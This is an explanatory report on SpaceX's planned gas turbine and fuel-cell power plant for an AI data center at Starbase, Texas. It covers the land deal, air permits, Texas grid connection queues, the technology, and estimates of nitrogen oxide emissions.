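# Environmental and energy concerns over SpaceX's gas-fired AI power plant at Starbase

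## The Starbase project and the terms needed to follow it

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk runs, plans to build a supercomputing center and a natural gas power plant on about 444 acres beside the Port of Brownsville, near the southern tip of Texas. The company estimates that the first phase will cost about $24 billion. The supercomputing center is a data center, a complex of buildings full of computer chips, where SpaceX intends to train artificial intelligence models. The power plant would supply it with electricity. Most of the environmental concern is about the plant, which would release air pollutants and greenhouse gases on the edge of a city of nearly 200,000 people.

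The $24 billion plan became public in early November 2026, when the city of Starbase gave notice of a 9 December public hearing on a tax abatement, an agreement by a local government to forgo some property tax for a set period. Starbase is a small municipality that SpaceX employees largely created around the company's South Texas headquarters. Bloomberg News reported the notice on 9 November, and a Russian summary of its story, ServerNews' *SpaceXAI планирует построить в Техасе ЦОД и газовую электростанцию за $24 миллиарда* (2026), adds that the city commission will also consider a development agreement on the day of the hearing. According to the notice, as Edwards reported in *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center* (2026), the $24 billion covers only an initial phase and expansions could follow. The technical detail comes mainly from two applications that SpaceX made to the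 Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state agency that issues air permits.

### The land, and how it left Brownsville

Coordinates in SpaceX's own paperwork place the project near the Brownsville Ship Channel, along the highway to the beach where the company launches its Starship rockets and roughly 13 miles west of the launch pad. Some reports put it at the beach, as the name Starbase suggests, and Edwards describes it as part of a complex around 20 miles east of Brownsville, but the coordinates are much closer to the city. The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) describes the paperwork in detail. It is a registration for gas turbines that a consulting firm sent to TCEQ for SpaceX on 8 September. SpaceX calls the site its "Boca Chica Facility", and the company's map shows a long tract running from the highway to the edge of the port, where petroleum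 tank farms line the channel.

On Saturday 29 August, at a six-hour special meeting, Brownsville's city commissioners voted unanimously to de-annex this land, or remove it from the city limits (Garcia, *SpaceX to fund Brownsville water projects in exchange for land*, 2026). SpaceX had asked for the change and in return agreed to give the city up to $220 million for water and wastewater projects, starting with $40 million and followed by six quarterly payments of $30 million. Garcia gives the area as roughly 445 acres and later reports say 444, but they refer to the same tract. Mosbrucker-Garza identifies the project site as the land that Brownsville had released a few months before (*Cameron County commissioners block tax break request for SpaceX’s $24B data center*, 2026).

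The commissioners voted without knowing what SpaceX would build. Sheila McCorkle, a SpaceX vice president, told them that the company wanted the land outside Brownsville because the city provided no services there, and that Starbase could provide them faster and more cheaply. Mayor John Cowen Jr. told The Texas Tribune that he believed SpaceX would carry rockets across the property and load them onto barges. That may still be part of the plan, since the tract gives access to the ship channel, but the $24 billion part was something else.

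The San Antonio Current reported that, with the vote, Brownsville gave up its zoning, permitting, ordinance and taxing authority over the tract. By November the land was in Starbase. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Plans $24 Billion First Phase for Texas AI Power and Computing* (2026) cites the hearing notice for a site of about 444 acres "in Starbase, east of Brownsville".

Garcia's *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (2026) explained the hearing notice in The Texas Tribune on 10 November. The local television station KRGV republished the story the next day as *SpaceX to build $24 billion data center in South Texas, sidestepping moratorium* (2026). Two pauses on data centers were under discussion in Texas that autumn, one in Brownsville and one for the whole state. KRGV's headline refers to Brownsville's, since the station's summary mentions a "local" moratorium that the project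 bypasses because its site is on de-annexed land.

Brownsville's planned 90-day pause grew out of a separate dispute, in which a company that never gave its name applied to turn a former Southwest Key building near the port into a data center and then withdrew. Days later, according to KRGV's *Brownsville puts data center projects on hold for 90 days*, city leaders moved ahead with a pause on all data center projects while they worked on regulations, and expected to make the pause final by September. That report came before the final votes, so it does not establish that the pause was legally in force when the land left the city. The commissioners had scheduled a workshop on the moratorium for the Tuesday after the Saturday vote.

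The permanent rules that Brownsville was considering would have affected SpaceX far more than a 90-day delay, which was minor for a project of this size. The San Antonio Current reported that the rules could have limited a data center to five acres and required it to be at least a mile from the nearest homes, schools or hospitals. A 444-acre campus could hardly have met the acreage limit. The city's rules no longer applied once the land left Brownsville, but this does not prove why SpaceX wanted it out. Activists argue that the timing was no coincidence, while McCorkle cited services as the reason.

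Moving the land from one city to another did not exempt the project from the state's pause on permits. In September, Governor Greg Abbott ordered TCEQ to stop issuing permits for data centers while the operator of the Texas grid gathered information about their effects. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026), the agency resumed issuing permits on Monday 16 November and approved SpaceX's turbines the same day.

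### Who owns it and what the computers are for

SpaceX is the applicant for both air permits and for the county tax break. Its interest in AI data centers dates largely from February 2026, when it acquired xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot. The 956 Report notes that the two companies tied the merger to plans for data centers in space. Because of the merger, SpaceX also operates xAI's two large data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, where a dispute over gas turbines began well before the one in Texas. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, and most of his voting power comes from a class of shares that carry ten votes each, InnovationMap reported when the company set the terms of its public share offering.

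SpaceX disclosed the purpose of the Texas site in stages. Its turbine registration of 8 September did not mention a data center. The company gave its primary business there as "Power Generation", but also entered industry code SIC 7374, which covers computer processing and data preparation. Job advertisements were more direct. The San Antonio Current found one for a lawyer to work on a data center in Brownsville, with duties that included on-site power generation, gas pipelines and air permits.

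SpaceX was explicit about the facility's purpose only in its second application to TCEQ, dated 13 November, which concerns fuel cells. These devices turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without a flame. In the application, SpaceX wrote that the facility would train an AI model for Starmind, its planned network of satellites that would serve as data centers, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Starbase Permit Request Lists 4.3 GW of Bloom Energy Fuel Cells* (2026). In late November the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites in the United States, approved the launch of one million satellites for the project, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *SpaceX拟为得州240亿美元数据中心部署约4.3吉瓦Bloom燃料电池* (2026).

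SpaceX needs a large building on the ground to train AI models. In training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers by passing huge amounts of data through it, which ties up many chips at once, often for weeks. Running the finished model takes far less computing per request and is easier to spread over many separate machines. *SpaceX хоче забезпечити центр обробки даних Starmind "брудною" енергією* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a report by the technology site TechCrunch, describes this split between training on the ground and running models in orbit. The Texas site would hold chips that SpaceX is designing for its satellites, and the models trained there would later run on the same kind of chips in orbit. Some reports therefore call the ground site the "Starmind data center", although the name belongs to the satellite network.

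There may be more than one data center on the land. According to 凤凰网's *SpaceX为Starmind数据中心申请燃料电池供电，排放许可面临合并审批争议* (2026), TechCrunch also described a separate facility that would use conventional AI chips and draw power from some of the gas turbines. If so, the fuel cells and the turbines would serve different computers. Trade press reports, such as Walton's *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (2026), have linked the fuel cells to the $24 billion project as a whole. Voltgrid News found nothing to show whether they would replace the turbines, add to them or serve another phase. SpaceX has not publicly clarified this. The answer affects how much gas the site would burn. It also affects which permit rules apply, because regulators sometimes count neighboring projects together.

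### Units, pollutants and agencies

Power is the rate at which a machine produces or uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is one million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A generator's rated capacity is the most power it is designed to deliver. The energy it produces over a year also depends on how many hours it runs and at what share of that capacity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy a 1 MW generator produces in an hour at full output, so the same generator produces 24 MWh in a day.

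In its turbine registration, SpaceX described 35 temporary turbines with a combined rated capacity of about 748 MW and eight larger ones, totaling about 708 MW, that would replace them. The fuel cells in the November application total about 4.3 GW, nearly six times the capacity of the temporary turbines. According to Voltgrid News, Investing.com compared that figure to more than four conventional nuclear reactors. All of this would be on-site power, which is electricity made at the data center for its own use. The industry also calls it behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through a utility's meter.

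Two pollutants matter most in what follows:

- Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are gases that form when fuel burns hot enough for nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine. In sunlight they help create ozone, which irritates the lungs, and they also contribute to fine particles.
- PM2.5 means particles less than 2.5 micrometers across, a small fraction of the width of a human hair. They can reach deep into the lungs, and some pass into the blood.

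The fuel-cell application lists carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds, a broad group of carbon-based vapors that also help form ozone. American air permits state amounts of all these pollutants in tons per year, meaning short tons of 2,000 pounds. The turbine permit allows up to 248 tons of NOx a year, or just under half a million pounds.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the federal air rules, and TCEQ applies them when it reviews permits in Texas. Local governments have no part in the permit decision. Starbase and Cameron County, which contains both Starbase and Brownsville, decide only whether to give up some of their own property tax. If either refused, the project would cost more but would not lose its permission to emit.

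### The "10 gigawatt" headline

One widely shared figure for the project's size does not match the filings. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a s $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer*, published on 11 November, gives the size as a "massive 10 gigawatt site". By then, SpaceX had asked TCEQ to authorize about 748 MW of turbines, less than a thirteenth of that. It filed for the fuel cells two days later, bringing the total to about 5 GW. The eight permanent turbines do not add to this total because they would replace the temporary ones.

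Nor does 10 GW fit the company as a whole. In July the two Memphis-area data centers had about 1 GW of computing capacity, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans Texas data center expansion, The Information reports* (2026). Adding that to everything in the Texas filings gives roughly 6 GW, most of it equipment that SpaceX has yet to install. (The sum is rough in another way too, since it mixes the capacity of computers with the capacity of generators.)

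SpaceX's 10-gigawatt project in Texas is a solar factory. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026) describes a plant in Bastrop with two floors, each making five gigawatts of solar cells. That figure measures the factory's output, not electricity use at Starbase. The headline may have confused the two, though nothing confirms this, or it may reflect a hope for the later expansions that the hearing notice allows for. The documented figures for Starbase so far are about 0.75 GW with a permit and about 4.3 GW under application.

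### Timeline to early December 2026

Much of the confusion in the coverage comes from the order of events. For example, the county received its tax application a month before SpaceX filed for the fuel cells, and county commissioners voted two weeks before the public learned of the fuel cells.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | SpaceX acquires xAI | The 956 Report |
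| 22 July | The Information reports that SpaceX is preparing at least one large data center in Texas | Reuters |
| 29 August | Brownsville votes to release about 445 acres from its city limits | Garcia |
| 8 September | SpaceX files with TCEQ for 35 temporary gas turbines and eight permanent ones | The 956 Report |
| 15 October | SpaceX applies to Cameron County for a tax abatement | Mosbrucker-Garza |
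| 3 November | A local news site publishes details of the turbine filing | The 956 Report |
| 9 November | SpaceX revises its county application; Bloomberg reports the Starbase hearing notice | Mosbrucker-Garza; ServerNews |
| 13 November | SpaceX applies to TCEQ for about 4.3 GW of fuel cells | Voltgrid News |
| 16 November | TCEQ approves the turbine permit | Edwards |
| 17 November | County commissioners vote 3–2 against taking the tax request further | Mosbrucker-Garza |
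| Late November | Federal regulators approve one million satellites for Starmind | 金融界 |
| 30 November | Bloomberg reports the fuel-cell application, which it obtained through a public records request | Voltgrid News |
| 1 December | TechCrunch reports that the fuel cells and turbines would serve separate data centers on the same land | 凤凰网 |
| 9 December | Scheduled date of the Starbase hearing | ServerNews |

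SpaceX has not said when any of the equipment will start running, and its turbine filing lists "TBD" for the start of both construction and operation. According to Mosbrucker-Garza, the company told the county to expect 500 jobs and, in the first year, $13.8 billion of taxable value from the $24 billion project. The price of the fuel cells is unknown, and neither SpaceX nor their maker, Bloom Energy, has confirmed a contract. As of 5 December, TCEQ had not yet decided on the fuel-cell application.

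## Why SpaceX would make its own electricity

A data center usually buys its electricity from the grid, but a large one in Texas that applies for a connection in 2027 may not learn until spring 2028 how much power it can have. SpaceX aims to have about 13 GW of data center capacity in 2027, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). This mismatch in timing probably explains most of the decision to build a power plant at Starbase.

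SpaceX has described the same approach for another Texas site, a chip factory it is developing with Tesla. "We're bringing our own power," Riley Trettel, who oversees energy and data center development for SpaceX, told a public meeting in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. He promised gas-fired plants and "very large battery arrays" for the factory (TechSpot, *SpaceX and Tesla plan their own natural gas power plants*, August 2026).

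### How a large customer joins the Texas grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state, while separate utilities own the transmission lines. ERCOT treats any site that needs 75 MW or more as a "large load". The temporary turbines at Starbase could supply ten times that. Until this year ERCOT and the utilities handled large loads one at a time, and ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes the sequence:

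1. The customer applies to the local transmission utility, pays a fee, and gives its peak demand and a timetable for reaching it. The utility notifies ERCOT.
2. The utility and ERCOT agree on what to study. The utility then models whether the grid could carry the new load, both in normal conditions and when something fails.
3. ERCOT reviews the results. It has ten business days for the preliminary report, which it can extend by 20, and another ten for the final one.
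4. If the grid needs new lines or equipment, the customer's timetable changes to fit the dates when they will be ready.
5. The customer signs the agreements, posts financial security, builds, and asks ERCOT for approval to switch on.

ERCOT's own deadlines are short, but utilities often had to repeat their studies. Many requests were for 1 GW or more, so a single new project could change the results for everyone else in the area.

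In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a replacement. ERCOT now studies all eligible projects together, beginning with a group called Batch Zero. Developers had until 10 July to submit their technical studies. ERCOT (2026) planned to tell them in spring 2027 how much of the power requested for each project the grid could reliably supply, which might be none for now. Developers would then have until about June to post financial security and prove that they control their sites. A plan for new transmission lines would follow in fall 2027.

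If SpaceX did not enter Starbase in Batch Zero, its next chance is Batch 1, which opens for applications in summer 2027. Batch Zero takes about 15 months from the July deadline to a transmission plan. At that pace, the Batch 1 plan would appear around fall 2028, and utilities would still have to build any lines it included.

### The 2025 law and the governor's audit

Batch Zero grew out of Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), a 2025 state law that ordered the utility commission to set connection standards for large loads. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* shows what those standards can mean for a developer. AEP Texas, a utility that covers much of South Texas, asks for proof of financing and site control, upfront construction money and a fee for ERCOT's study. Developers must also disclose where they plan to get their power and whether they have filed overlapping requests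 elsewhere.

Under SB 6, if the owner of an existing stand-alone power plant wants to pair it with a new large load behind the same grid connection, ERCOT must also study the arrangement and the commission must approve it. SpaceX would build new generators, so this review should not affect Starbase. ERCOT's process covers customers that connect to its transmission system, so a data center that never connects would not need to go through it.

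Connecting to the grid then became slower. On 3 August Governor Abbott paused new data center connections and told regulators to verify the projects first, including their ownership, public subsidies, water use and plans for on-site power. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of projects and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Utility Dive reported that about 300 data centers were in Batch Zero at the time.

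ERCOT missed its August date for sorting the projects. It issued conditional classifications on 3 September, according to the law firm Baker Botts' note *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). At the start of December, developers still had to pass verification before those classifications became final, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page. When SpaceX received its turbine permit in mid-November, data centers in Batch Zero still had no firm place in the study.

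### The size of the queue

Large loads waiting to connect to the ERCOT grid totaled 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By August 2026 the total was about 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. The most power the grid has ever delivered at once is 91.1 GW, on 22 July 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026).

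Most of these projects have barely started. Data Center Frontier broke down ERCOT's count for April 2026, which covered requests through 2033:

| Status in April 2026 | GW |
| --- | --- |
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 |
| Studies under ERCOT review | 93.7 |
| Agreements and other requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Running | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 |

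*Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) quotes James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, as saying that speculation by developers had inflated queues across the country, "especially in ERCOT". The table supports Burke, since 72% of the requested power had no study behind it. A serious applicant may therefore face much less competition than 474 GW suggests, particularly after the deadline for financial commitments in mid-2027, but it still has to wait while ERCOT determines which applicants are serious.

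Firmer demand is also high, with AEP Texas alone holding contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030. The turbines and fuel cells planned for Starbase could supply about 5 GW, nearly enough for all the large loads that were running on the Texas grid in April.

### How soon SpaceX could get the machines

Buying large gas turbines also means a long wait. Manufacturers are backlogged into the early 2030s, partly because they find it hard to expand production, according to Сизов. Unless SpaceX has already secured its eight permanent turbines, the "temporary" ones might have to run for years.

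Mobile turbines can arrive sooner because a company can rent them or move ones it already has. SpaceX knows this method from Memphis, where xAI used truck-mounted turbines to avoid waiting for the grid. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe "relocating mobile turbines" as part of SpaceX's wider building plan, but this does not establish where the 35 units for Starbase would come from.

Bloom Energy is appealing because it can expand production faster. Bill Thayer, a senior vice president at Bloom, told a TechCrunch conference this year that the company expected to make 4 to 5 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2027, twice its current rate.

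At today's rate, Bloom would need 21 to 26 months to make 4.3 GW of fuel cells, even if it sold none to anyone else. At its target rate, it would need 10 to 13 months. The actual time would fall between the two, because the factory has to grow first. If output rises steadily through 2027, Bloom would make roughly 3 to 3.75 GW that year, and the last of SpaceX's units would leave the factory in early 2028. If SpaceX got only half of Bloom's production, the order would take until the end of 2028 or the first half of 2029.

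All of this assumes an order that neither company has confirmed. An air permit would allow SpaceX to install the fuel cells but would not require it to buy any. SpaceX could also apply for the full 4.3 GW now and build it in stages.

### Whether 13 GW in 2027 is realistic

On SpaceX's first earnings call, Musk gave a target of 10 GW in 2027 across all of the company's data centers. SpaceX has since raised that target to about 13 GW, which is about 13 times the capacity that the two Memphis-area data centers had in July. The "10 gigawatt site" in the Tom's Hardware headline more likely comes from the original target than from the Bastrop solar factory.

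Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction, think SpaceX can do it. In early November they counted 3.6 GW of capacity under construction and identified more than 9 GW in total. They also point to SpaceX's speed in the Memphis area, where one building took about five months and they expect another to take about four. SemiAnalysis says it told clients about new sites at Starbase and Memphis on 14 September, eight weeks before the Starbase hearing notice made news.

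SemiAnalysis sells this kind of information to the industry, and the article repeatedly advertises its paid databases. It had also argued two months earlier that 10 GW was feasible, so it had a reputation to defend. Even by its own numbers, the capacity it has found falls up to 4 GW short of the target. It has found even less electricity, a little over 8 GW, and notes that SpaceX often identifies a power supply only after construction begins.

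The 2027 target is also doubtful because Bloom probably could not deliver all 4.3 GW of fuel cells in time. Unless SpaceX finds other generating equipment, Starbase cannot contribute its full 5 GW that year. A smaller first stage looks much more achievable because the turbines already have a permit.

### What it means for other electricity customers

On-site power would spare other Texans some costs. The state spreads the cost of most transmission lines across the grid's customers, so new lines for a large data center can raise bills for people who don't benefit from them. Starbase also wouldn't compete with other customers for grid power. Texas added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media, and the Starbase project could use more than a fifth of that.

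Keeping a data center off the grid saves other customers less money because the data center doesn't help pay for the existing power lines. It also burns gas that other power plants could have used, so it can still affect electricity prices through the price of fuel.

Keeping a data center off the grid avoids a reliability risk for other customers. Large data centers can disconnect almost instantly when grid voltage dips, and a sudden loss of demand can upset the grid as badly as a sudden loss of supply. ERCOT reported in June that four groups of large loads could together drop more than 3.2 GW of demand in such an event.

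In exchange, SpaceX would give up the Texas grid's mix of wind, solar, nuclear, coal and gas power. Blockspace's *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* reported that solar farms and batteries made up 77% of the 432 GW of generation waiting to connect in late 2025, while gas made up 48 GW. A data center that ran only on its own gas machines would not get the cleaner power that those projects would bring to the grid as they opened.

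The grid's average emissions are a poor benchmark for the Starbase plant because existing wind and solar farms would not produce more electricity when a new customer started drawing power around the clock. At night, the extra electricity would come largely from gas plants. Connecting to the grid would therefore have a modest environmental advantage at first, which would grow only if the new demand led companies to build more clean generation.

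SpaceX would also have to provide its own backup. On the grid, hundreds of power plants can cover for one that fails. At Starbase, one turbine failure would cut capacity by about 3% if the plant had 35 turbines of about 21 MW each, or by 12.5% if it had eight of about 88 MW. SpaceX would then need to use spare turbines or slow its computers down. Spare turbines would not help if the gas supply failed. Gas supply failures can also disrupt the grid, as they did in Texas during the winter storm of February 2021.

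ERCOT has created two options between these extremes. A site with its own generators can count them against the transmission capacity it needs, which makes it easier to connect. Alternatively, a customer can connect before all the new lines are finished if it lets ERCOT cut its consumption when local lines are overloaded. SpaceX could start Starbase on gas and use one of these options later, if ERCOT keeps them for future batches.

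### What batteries and solar could do

Batteries store electricity but do not generate it, so they cannot replace the turbines or fuel cells on their own. They can keep the computers running while a spare generator starts. They can also absorb swings in a data center's demand, which jumps up and down within seconds because thousands of chips training one model tend to speed up and pause together.

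SpaceX is already installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries at Colossus 2, its newer Memphis-area data center, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. That could replace the full output of Starbase's temporary turbines for almost eight hours, or of the fuel cells for about 80 minutes. Reports have also mentioned $250 million of Megapacks, the large batteries that Tesla makes. At an illustrative price of $250 per kilowatt-hour, that money would buy 1 GWh, enough to replace the turbines for 80 minutes or the fuel cells for 14.

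Solar panels could supply the energy that batteries lack, but they need far more land than SpaceX has at the port. A solar farm in Texas produces about a quarter of its rated capacity on average over the year, and a common rule of thumb is 5 to 7 acres per megawatt. On those assumptions:

| To match the full output of | Solar capacity | Land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary turbines (748 MW) | About 3 GW | 15,000 to 21,000 acres |
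| Fuel cells (4.3 GW) | About 17 GW | 86,000 to 120,000 acres |

Even the smaller solar farm would need at least 34 times as much land as the 444-acre Starbase tract, plus over 10 GWh of batteries to get through a 14-hour night. Several cloudy days in a row would require much more storage or backup gas generators.

Time is less of an obstacle, because developers can often build a solar farm of a few hundred megawatts within a year or two of securing the land and permits. That compares well with the wait for a large turbine, but reaching 3 GW would mean building around ten such farms at once. SpaceX controls more than 13,000 acres around its chip factory site in Grimes County, but that land is hundreds of miles from Starbase. Electricity generated there would have to travel over the grid, so SpaceX would again have to wait in ERCOT's queue.

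## The turbines and fuel cells, and what comes out of them

The turbines and fuel cells in SpaceX's filings would both run on natural gas, but the temporary turbines would release roughly 25 to 46 times as much NOx as the fuel cells for the same amount of electricity.

### The equipment

The turbine figures below come from the registration that The 956 Report obtained, and the fuel cell count comes from 凤凰网's account of the November application.

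| Equipment | Number | Rated capacity of each | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GE Vernova TM2500 (Plus) Gen 6 | 6 | 25.4 MW | 152 MW |
| GE Vernova TM2500 (+G4) Gen 8 | 2 | 27.4 MW | 55 MW |
| Mitsubishi FT8 | 9 | 27.1 MW | 244 MW |
| Solar SMT-130 | 18 | 16.48 MW | 297 MW |
| All temporary turbines | 35 | | 748 MW |
| GE Vernova 7E (replacements) | 8 | 88.56 MW | 708 MW |
| Bloom fuel cells | More than 13,000 | About 0.33 MW | About 4,300 MW |

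The TM2500 and the FT8 are jet engines adapted to drive generators, and operators can move them by trailer. The SMT-130, which is also mobile, burns gas and is made by Solar, a subsidiary of Caterpillar. A developer would normally choose one or two models, because each needs its own spare parts and trained mechanics. The mix of four suggests that SpaceX took the machines it could get quickly.

The 7E is a "frame" turbine, a heavier design that sits on a permanent foundation.

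The figure of 13,000 fuel cells counts cabinets. Dividing 4.3 GW by 13,000 gives about 330 kilowatts, roughly the output of one of Bloom's standard units. Each cabinet contains thousands of thin ceramic cells, so the site would have many millions of them.

### How a gas turbine makes power and pollution

A gas turbine produces electricity in four steps:

1. A compressor draws in air and squeezes it to more than ten times normal pressure.
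2. Natural gas burns in the compressed air, inside a chamber called the combustor.
3. The hot gas expands through rows of blades and spins a shaft.
4. The shaft drives a generator. It also drives the compressor, which takes about half of the turbine's power or more.

Most of the fuel's energy leaves in the exhaust, which is still at around 500°C. Turbines of these types typically turn 33% to 38% of the fuel's energy into electricity. The 7E is at the low end of that range, so replacing the temporary units with it would not necessarily save gas.

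NOx forms because air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen molecules are hard to break, but above roughly 1,500°C loose oxygen atoms in the flame start to split them:

O + N₂ → NO + N

N + O₂ → NO + O

The second reaction frees another oxygen atom, which can react with another nitrogen molecule, and the process continues as long as the gas stays hot enough. Its rate rises steeply with temperature, so a few hot spots can produce much of a flame's NOx.

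Carbon monoxide, by contrast, escapes where the flame is too cool or where the gas touches a cooler wall. When methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, burns, its carbon first becomes carbon monoxide and then takes on a second oxygen atom to become carbon dioxide. This last step needs heat, oxygen and time, so cooling can leave some of the carbon monoxide unburned. Small amounts of unburned fuel and partly burned compounds such as formaldehyde escape for the same reason.

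Engineers therefore aim for a flame cool enough to limit NOx but hot enough to burn the carbon completely. That temperature range is narrow, and turbines tend to drift out of it when they run well below full output. This could matter at Starbase, because the plant would have no connection to the Texas grid, according to *SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCE) Wins Texas Air Permit 24 Days Early* (Scott, 2026). SpaceX could not sell surplus power to keep its turbines at a steady output, so their output would have to follow the computers' demand, except where batteries smoothed it out.

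### Cleaner flames and cleaner exhaust

Manufacturers can prevent some NOx from forming in the flame. A low-NOx burner mixes the gas with plenty of extra air before lighting it, which makes the flame cooler and more even. Many mobile turbines spray water into the flame instead. With either method, a turbine's exhaust usually contains about 9 to 25 parts per million (ppm) of NOx.

To go much lower, an operator has to treat the exhaust. The standard method is selective catalytic reduction (SCR). The operator sprays ammonia into the exhaust, which then flows through a honeycomb coated with a catalyst, a material that speeds up a chemical reaction. The ammonia turns the NOx back into nitrogen and water:

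4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O

SCR can remove 90% or more of the NOx, but some of the ammonia escapes in the exhaust and can form fine particles in the outside air. A separate oxidation catalyst turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and destroys much of the formaldehyde. Both catalysts have to warm up before they work properly, so the exhaust is briefly dirtier each time a turbine starts.

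The 956 Report reproduced a turbine diagram from SpaceX's registration that includes a stage for exhaust treatment. The label does not show which treatment SpaceX would use or how well it would work, but SpaceX could hardly meet its permit without selective catalytic reduction (SCR). If the exhaust contained 15 to 25 ppm of NOx, 35 turbines at full output would emit the 248 tons allowed per year in about four to seven weeks.

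Another Texas gas plant gives an idea of what good controls can achieve. In a permit that followed the full federal review, TCEQ limited the plant's turbines to 2 ppm of NOx and 2 ppm of carbon monoxide, averaged over three hours, except during startup, shutdown and maintenance. The plant has an advantage over mobile turbines because making steam from its exhaust heat cools the exhaust to a temperature that suits the catalyst. Operators of turbines without a steam system may have to mix in cool air instead.

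### Power without a flame

A solid oxide fuel cell has a fuel side, the anode, and an air side, the cathode. Between them is a solid ceramic layer called the electrolyte. Kilgore (2026), in *SpaceX's Ambitious AI Data Center Project at Starbase*, describes the central reaction. With the preparation of the fuel included, the process goes like this:

1. Filters remove sulfur from the natural gas, because sulfur would damage the cells.
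2. Hot steam reacts with the methane and produces hydrogen and carbon monoxide.
3. On the air side, oxygen picks up electrons and becomes electrically charged ions.
4. The ions pass through the ceramic, which blocks both the electrons and the nitrogen in the air.
5. On the fuel side, the ions combine with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide. This makes water and carbon dioxide and releases the electrons.
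6. The electrons travel back to the air side through a wire, as an electric current.

The chemistry adds up to the same result as a flame:

CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂O

Nearly all the carbon in the gas still ends up in the air as carbon dioxide, so a fuel cell can emit less carbon dioxide than a turbine only by getting more electricity from each unit of gas.

NOx formation, by contrast, depends on temperature. The fuel cells run at very roughly 800°C, far too cool for much NOx to form, and the nitrogen stays on the air side.

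Oracle's *How fuel cells work* (2026) goes further and describes the process as free of combustion. Oracle plans to use Bloom's equipment at Project Jupiter, a group of AI data centers in New Mexico. Its description is accurate for the cells but not for a complete unit. The cells cannot use all the fuel, because any part that ran short would be damaged. A typical system burns the leftover fuel and uses the heat to warm the incoming air. This produces a little NOx and can leave traces of carbon monoxide and organic compounds unburned.

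In its application, SpaceX projects that the thousands of units will together emit 57 tons of NOx, 188 tons of volatile organic compounds and 245 tons of carbon monoxide a year. The carbon monoxide comes to about 38 pounds a year per cabinet, or a tenth of a pound a day.

The application also lists biogas and hydrogen as possible fuels, according to Kilgore. Hydrogen contains no carbon, so cells running on pure hydrogen would emit no carbon dioxide or carbon monoxide. The projected 245 tons must therefore be based on a carbon-containing fuel, almost certainly natural gas.

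### NOx per megawatt-hour

Yearly totals are a poor way to compare the two technologies when one plant would be so much larger than the other. Emissions per megawatt-hour give a fairer comparison. 凤凰网 cites an estimate that the 35 turbines would emit about 458 tons of NOx if they ran at full output all year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the calculation for the turbines is:

- 748 MW × 8,760 hours = 6.55 million MWh
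- 458 tons × 2,000 pounds = 916,000 pounds
- 916,000 pounds ÷ 6.55 million MWh = 0.14 pounds per MWh

The same calculation for the fuel cells gives about 0.003 pounds per MWh. The table also includes a more favorable case for the turbines, in which they run at full output all year and stay within the permit limit of 248.86 tons.

| | NOx per year | Electricity per year | NOx per MWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
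| Turbines, reported full-load estimate | 458 tons | 6.55 million MWh | 0.14 lb |
| Turbines, full output within the permit limit | 248.86 tons | 6.55 million MWh | 0.076 lb |
| Fuel cells, SpaceX's projection | 57 tons | 37.7 million MWh | 0.003 lb |

The fuel cells emit far less in both cases. Turbines that emit 0.14 pounds of NOx per MWh would release about 2,600 tons a year if SpaceX used them to generate the whole 4.3 GW.

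The 458-ton estimate is the weak point in this comparison because its origin is unclear. 凤凰网 credits it only to unnamed media. It may come from SpaceX's own registration. Applicants for air permits normally list the most that each unit could emit in an hour, and someone could have added up those rates and multiplied by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. In that case, the hourly total for all 35 turbines would be about 105 pounds. Nothing published so far confirms this guess.

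The estimate is at least technically plausible, because it corresponds to around 3.6 ppm of NOx in the exhaust, which turbines with SCR can realistically achieve. The more favorable case would require about 2 ppm, which is as strict as the limit at the other Texas plant.

If 458 tons is right, the permit would not let SpaceX run all 35 temporary turbines at full output all year. It would allow about 54% of their maximum yearly production, or what 19 of them would generate running nonstop. SpaceX could still run all 35 at once for part of the year, or it might want some as spares. Either way, the average power supply would be closer to 400 MW than to 748 MW.

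### Which eight turbines would stay

Reports differ on which turbines SpaceX would keep. According to 凤凰网, eight of the original 35 would power the separate data center that TechCrunch described, and those eight alone would emit 244 tons of NOx a year. But SpaceX wrote in the registration that the first turbines would run "on a temporary basis pending installation of permanent units". The permanent units are the eight new 7Es.

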